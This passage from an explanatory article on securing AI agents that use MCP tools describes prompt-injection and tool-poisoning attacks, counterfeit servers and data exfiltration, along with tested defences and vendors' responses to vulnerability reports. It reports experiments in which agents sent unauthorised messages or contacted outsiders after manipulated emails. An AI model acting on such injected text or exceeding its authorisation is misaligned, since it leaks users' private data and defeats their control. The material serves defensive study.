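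People who hold this view want protection that does not depend on the user's attention. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Anthropic opposes rules requiring a person to approve every action, arguing that they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. But it also says its automated check should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

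The evidence favours the second view for questions that need technical knowledge, such as whether a command is dangerous or a tool description contains a hidden instruction. The evidence is less clear for personal data. Users can decide without technical knowledge whether they want a pharmacy to have their diagnosis, and no automated check can determine their preference. But they need accurate information about who is requesting the data and what will happen to it, and the application can supply only some of that information.

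### An approval screen for a medicine reminder

Suppose the user picks the pharmacy's reminder template and enters a medicine and a time. Before sending anything, the application could show a short summary. The last column gives the source of each item, because the application can check some items but has to rely on the pharmacy for the rest.

| Item | What the screen shows | Source |
|---|---|---|
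| Requester | Example Pharmacy, with the domain its server uses | Pharmacy for the name; application for the domain |
| Data | Medicine: metformin. Time: 8 a.m. Medical condition: blank | Application |
| Recipient | The pharmacy's server, outside this computer | Application |
| Purpose of asking for the condition | To add advice about meals and timing | Pharmacy |
| Optional or required | Condition optional; the reminder works without it | Pharmacy |

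The condition field starts empty, so the user has to act to disclose anything. The send and cancel buttons are equally prominent. The screen labels the purpose as the pharmacy's own statement, so that it does not look verified by the application. All of this appears on the screen itself, because Utz and colleagues found that adding a link to a privacy policy did not make people more likely to interact with a banner.

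With this information, the user can see that they lose only the extra advice if they leave the condition blank. The screen also comes closer to meeting the GDPR's conditions for consent than a field labelled only "Medical condition", because it states a purpose and makes refusal easy.

To limit habituation, the application could show the full screen only when a server asks for a new kind of personal information, and skip it for later reminders about the same medicine. The application would need a way to recognise personal information, and it would sometimes miss a sensitive question with a harmless-sounding label.

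A dishonest supplier could still defeat parts of the design by stating a false purpose, marking the condition as required or passing the answer on to another company, and the application could not detect any of this. The domain would help a user who knew the real pharmacy's address, but not one dealing with it for the first time.

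## Tests of protective measures and the dispute over responsibility

Users cannot tell from an approval screen whether a supplier is lying, so developers and researchers have proposed measures that depend less on the user. They have tested only a few of these measures against malicious tool descriptions.

| Measure | What it can stop | What it cannot stop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning descriptions | Text that reads like a command | Believable false statements; harmful code | Tested on 45 attack scenarios |
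| Recording a fingerprint of approved text | Silent changes to a description | Text that was false from the start; changes to code | Proposal |
| Rejecting duplicate names | A tool that takes another tool's exact name | Similar names; malicious tools with new names | Measured in one framework |
| Signed definitions | Forged or altered definitions | A dishonest supplier with its own signature | Prototype without attack tests |
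| Verified publisher names | Use of another company's verified name | A dishonest publisher with its own name | In use, effect not measured |
| Limits on data and outgoing traffic | Access to protected data; transfers to unapproved addresses | Data sent to an approved server | Recommendations; indirect evidence from one framework |
| Model training | Many commands in descriptions | Convincing false context | Tested; large differences between models |

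### Scanning descriptions

A scanner checks each tool description when the application loads it, before the model processes it. None of the frameworks in the July 2026 tests had one, so Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looked for encoded text, unusually long descriptions and text resembling an instruction.

Researchers tested a set of three checks on the 95 tool descriptions in their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 ordinary descriptions from ten servers. The checks rejected 20 of the scenarios (44%) and flagged 9 of the ordinary descriptions (7.2%). The check for instruction-like text caught all 20 scenarios, while the other two caught no others and added three false alarms.

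Better rules alone would not bring the detection rate to 100%, because some scenarios placed the malicious text outside the description, where this kind of scanner does not check. The false alarms may be harder to fix. Six of the nine flagged descriptions mentioned another tool on the same server, for example to recommend it for a particular job. Such mentions are useful documentation, but they have the same form as an attack that redirects the model to a different tool.

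At that rate, someone with 50 legitimate tools could expect three or four false alarms. An application that blocked the flagged tools would lose their functions, and one that asked the user about them would add to the requests that people already approve without reading. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well agents worked with the scanner on.

Trained detectors do not necessarily recognise prompt injections. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard on 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which claimed an authorisation the user had not given in one email and made an ordinary request in the other. Each detector's score was how often it would rate a random email with a false claim as more suspicious than a random email without one. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59,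 compared with 0.5 for guessing.

This was a hard test because nothing in an email's wording shows whether an authorisation is genuine. But a scanner of tool descriptions would have the same difficulty with a false claim that the law requires certain data.

MindGuard, a detector cited by Shaikh and Montaruli, monitors the model instead of the text. It analyses how strongly the model's decision draws on each part of its input. Its reported precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 94–99% in testing. That share would be lower where attacks are rare. MindGuard also needs access to the model's internals, which developers who use a model through an API do not have.

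### Fingerprints and duplicate names

An application can detect changes made after approval by storing a hash of the approved text, which is a short string computed from the text that changes if even one character does. At each new connection, the application recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. Shaikh and Montaruli propose this for descriptions and schemas but have not tested it, and none of the frameworks they examined does it.

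A fingerprint would have exposed the changed description in the WhatsApp demonstration, but not the counterfeit Postmark server, whose malicious change was in its code.

Fingerprints also cannot distinguish an attack from a corrected typing error, so honest updates could trigger many more requests for approval. At present, many applications request approval too rarely. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a server that the user already trusts can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without any approval.

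The framework Pydantic AI refuses to load two tools with the same name, a rule that reduced successful attacks without examining any text. In 14 of Shaikh and Montaruli's scenarios, the malicious tool had the name of a legitimate one. Pydantic AI stopped with an error before the model received anything, and 250 attacks failed this way. In its remaining 492 valid runs, 123 attacks succeeded (25.0%), about the same rate as in most other set-ups. The rule therefore appears to explain all of Pydantic AI's lower overall rate (16.6%), and it gave no protection against attacks that used other names.

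Some other frameworks might also have blocked a few of these attacks. For five of them, including LangChain, the researchers' own connecting code kept the malicious tool when two tools had the same name, because the standard connectors would have failed or dropped one of them.

The rule has a drawback, since a user may want two legitimate servers that use the same tool name. Adding each server's identifier to its tool names, as the MCP maintainers advise, avoids the conflict. However, both tools then remain available, and the model may choose the wrong one.

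### Signatures and verified publishers

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP that combines fingerprints with digital signatures. It works as follows:

1. The supplier creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which applications obtain from a source they trust.
2. The supplier uses the private key to sign the tool's full definition, including its description, version number and required permissions.
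3. The application uses the public key to check who signed the definition and whether anyone has altered it since.
4. The user approves the tool, and the application stores the version and a fingerprint.
5. If the supplier changes the definition, it has to issue and sign a new version, and the application asks the user again.

An impostor could copy the pharmacy's tool description word for word but could not sign it with the pharmacy's key. The application can detect the impostor's copy only if it has the right public key for the pharmacy. A fraudster could also validly sign a misleading description under a different company name.

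Signing a tool's definition does not prevent the code behind it from changing. Bhatt and colleagues partly address this by adding a fingerprint of the tool's interface, meaning the requests it accepts and the responses it returns. But a server can secretly copy an email to an outside address without changing its interface.

Bhatt and colleagues built a prototype to show that their design is feasible, but report no tests against attacks. They acknowledge that the design would slow calls, require suppliers to manage keys securely and help little until many suppliers and applications adopted it. The proposal covers tools but not prompt templates.

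Registries can also verify publishers. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) explain in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that the official MCP registry requires proof that a publisher controls a GitHub repository or web domain, but does not require a code review, security audit or malware scan. Errico and colleagues, who work for technology companies including the security firm Darktrace, worry that users will assume someone has inspected every listed server.

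Verification helps most when the real company has published something to compare against. When Errico and colleagues wrote, Slack had no official MCP server, but two unofficial Python packages had names that looked official. Users had no genuine server to compare them with, as happened with Postmark on npm.

### Limits on data and outgoing traffic

Other measures are meant to limit the damage when a model obeys malicious text. In their March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers discuss what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak data to an attacker, and removing any one of them blocks this kind of theft. The risk depends on everything the user has connected, so a tool that is harmless on its own can add the missing element.

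One suggestion in the post is for an application to treat a session as contaminated once the model has processed untrusted content, and then block outgoing actions or ask for approval. This suits malicious emails and web pages, which arrive partway through a task. But a tool description from an untrusted server may be in the context from the start, so the restrictions would have to apply to the whole session.

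The NSA recommends confining tools to sandboxes, denying them access to files and networks they don't need, and filtering outgoing connections to allow only specified addresses. For tasks involving private data, the NSA prefers a server on the organisation's own machines.

Shaikh and Montaruli's results for the framework AG2 give some idea of the effect of such limits, although the researchers did not test them deliberately. Models in AG2 still generated the harmful calls, but the component that carries out calls rarely completed the outgoing request, so nothing reached the researchers' receiving server. They did not check whether AG2 also failed to complete legitimate requests, so the apparent protection may simply be a fault.

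A filter on outgoing traffic does not stop data from going to a server that the user has approved. In about half of the successful attacks in the study, the agent made the harmful call to one of the malicious server's own tools. A filter that allowed connections to that server would let through both the call and a diagnosis that someone typed into the server's prompt template. Errico and colleagues add that an agent connected to several servers can carry data between otherwise separate networks.

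More precise rules could help. Bhatt and colleagues suggest checking every call against a written policy on which tool may use which data, and under what conditions. For example, a policy could prevent a weather tool from receiving the contents of a file. Experts would have to write and maintain these policies.

### Training models and setting boundaries

In the July 2026 tests, the model mattered far more than the framework, so choosing a resistant model is the best-supported protection against poisoned tool descriptions. But Shaikh and Montaruli point out that no model provider guarantees a level of resistance by contract, and an update could change how resistant a model is.

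Training can also have side effects. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign-70B, a version trained to resist prompt injection. In one test the user asked only for a summary of some emails, so the agent should not have sent any replies.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a reply to an ordinary email without permission | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Sent a reply to an email with a false claim of authorisation | 54.0% | 88.2% |
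| Reported a known type of injection when told to look for suspicious content | 89.8% | 54.6% |

Neither model obeyed any of the roughly 4,300 human-written injections behind the last row, but SecAlign was much less likely to alert the user to them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training may have assumed a simpler setting in which the model should never act on outside content. The result comes from one open model tested on emails, and the low rates of Anthropic's newer models show that training need not have this effect.

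In another of their tests, agents overreached less when the user stated a clear limit. The agents received 100 email threads, each containing one task the user had authorised and one unauthorised request to contact an outsider. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user's instructions also said that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. The agents still completed the authorised task at a high rate. The test did not include an attacker, so it does not show whether a stated limit withstands deliberate deception.

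### Five rejected reports

Before publishing their study, Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations. Two went to LangChain, and one each to the maintainers of the MCP software development kit, to Microsoft (about its AutoGen framework) and to deepset, which makes the Haystack framework. The organisations rejected all five.

MCP's maintainers replied that the protection against a change after approval is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". Their objection to relying on notifications is hard to dispute, because a malicious server can omit them, whereas the application handles every call and can stop it. But review is also weak, because applications often hide the important part of a call and people approve most of what they see. An application could compare fingerprints to detect changes without any notification from the server, and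 the development kit could conveniently provide that function.

LangChain said of its library, "This is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation." Developers need a library that passes text on predictably. LangChain cannot tell which servers a particular developer trusts, and a filter with a false-alarm rate of 7% would break legitimate tools in products LangChain has never seen. However, the library could offer an optional warning and still pass the text on unchanged. LangChain's defence is also weaker for the other report it received, about a function that did not check tool inputs against their schemas. Such a check requires no judgement about meaning. LangChain replied that the function was working as intended.

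**Microsoft** answered that the attacker must already control the server, and that "AutoGen explicitly documents MCP servers as trusted". For a server on the user's own computer this is a strong argument, since it may already have access to the user's files. It is weaker for a remote server, which has no such access and can use a tool description to reach data held by the user's other tools. (AutoGen is a separate project from AG2, the framework in the main tests.)

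deepset called the behaviour "trusted configuration behavior rather than a framework vulnerability". It expects developers to vet an MCP server as they would any outside service, and it agreed to make this clearer in its documentation. The developer who adds a server is well placed to decide whether to trust its supplier. However, an MCP server can send the model new documentation long after the vetting is over, whereas a developer reads an ordinary service's documentation once, while building the product.

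Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that there is a "structural accountability vacuum", in which developers at every layer assign responsibility to another layer. The replies are more consistent than this suggests. MCP's maintainers, Microsoft and deepset all leave the task to whoever builds the application or chooses its servers, and LangChain's reply is compatible with that. But there is no evidence that these people know about the task and can carry it out, and most of the client applications that Huang and colleagues examined did not check descriptions. The sample of replies is small and includes none from model providers or the makers of popular chat applications.

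Rostamzadeh and colleagues propose assigning each threat to the earliest layer that has enough information and authority to prevent it, with a second layer as a fallback. They find that existing defences concentrate on tools and leave gaps in applications, network connections and the supply chain. By their principle, comparing fingerprints seems to be the application's job, because the application holds the approved text and can refuse to load a new version.

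### What official guidance asks of each party

The NSA published its guidance in May 2026. OWASP's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers* (2025) is for organisations that connect to other people's servers, and its February 2026 guide, which Cyber Compliance Watch summarises, is for developers who build MCP servers.

| Party | NSA | OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol maintainers | Write clearer specifications | – |
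| Developers | Validate inputs, sandbox tools, sign messages and treat outputs as untrusted | Servers: sign tools cryptographically, isolate sessions and never pass a user's access token on to another service |
| Organisations that use servers | Choose maintained projects, audit code, filter outgoing traffic, log calls and search for unapproved servers | Find servers through secure channels, sandbox the client, grant minimal access and keep people involved |

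OWASP's *MCP Top 10*, which is still in beta, includes tool poisoning, supply-chain attacks, missing logs and unapproved servers. It mainly describes the risks and does not assign responsibility for addressing them.

The NSA concludes that MCP's security is "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". The recipients who rejected the reports also say that security currently depends on implementers, but the NSA treats this as a reason for caution. Its advice suits organisations with a security team. Someone who connects a pharmacy server to a chat app at home will not set up a filtering proxy or audit code, so the app's developer would have to provide equivalent protection.

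Developers may also have more to do since the July 2026 version of the protocol. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that it moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and to the machines where agents run. Kale, who builds agent systems, gives three main reasons:

- Without sessions, a check at the start of a connection no longer covers later requests, so developers need to check each one.
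- The identifiers that replace sessions can appear in the conversation, where malicious text could expose or replace them.
- MCP Apps bring familiar weaknesses of websites into the application.

The change may be smaller than Kale suggests. The NSA's guidance, written before the new version, already noted that developers could choose whether to link a session to a user's identity. Developers who had relied on sessions for security have new work, but they already had many of the duties.

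### Whether prevention can ever be complete

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack based on false context without also blocking some legitimate requests. Suppose a tool description says that the user's insurer requires a diagnosis before the pharmacy can send reminders. The claim may be true, or a fraudster may have invented it. If the agent cannot check, it has the same information in both cases and must comply with the same probability, *p*. It complies with the fraudster with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the honest pharmacy with probability 1 − *p*, so reducing either error rate increases the other by the same amount.

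The argument applies only where the agent cannot tell the cases apart. An agent might be able to do so by checking a signature, asking the user or looking at the insurer's own records. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not proved that indistinguishable cases will always exist, since that depends on what the agent can verify. They expect such cases to become more common as agents work more independently. Shaikh and Montaruli cite the work as "an impossibility result" without mentioning that it is limited to these cases.

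An experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggests that current agents are far from this theoretical limit and often accept claims they have reason to doubt. An attacker model wrote emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had authorised it only to read. The attacker revised each email after a failure, for up to 15 rounds in each of three separate attempts. The assistant sent an unauthorised message in 96.7% of the 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The most successful emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases, without further changes.

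If some attacks will always succeed, the amount of harm each one can do matters as much as how often they work. Suppose 1 in 100 unverifiable requests is fraudulent, and that refusing an honest request causes 1 unit of harm while falling for a fraudulent one causes 1,000. Over 100 requests, always complying causes 1,000 units of harm and always refusing causes 99, so the agent should refuse. If limits on its access reduced the harm of a successful fraud to 10 units, always complying would cause only 10 units and become the better choice. Such limits can therefore make an agent more useful as well as safer, because it can accept honest requests it would otherwise have to refuse.

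This works best for actions that an application can contain or reverse, such as editing a backed-up file. It does not work once a diagnosis has been disclosed, so the agent should not fill in a field that asks for one unless the user has decided to share it.
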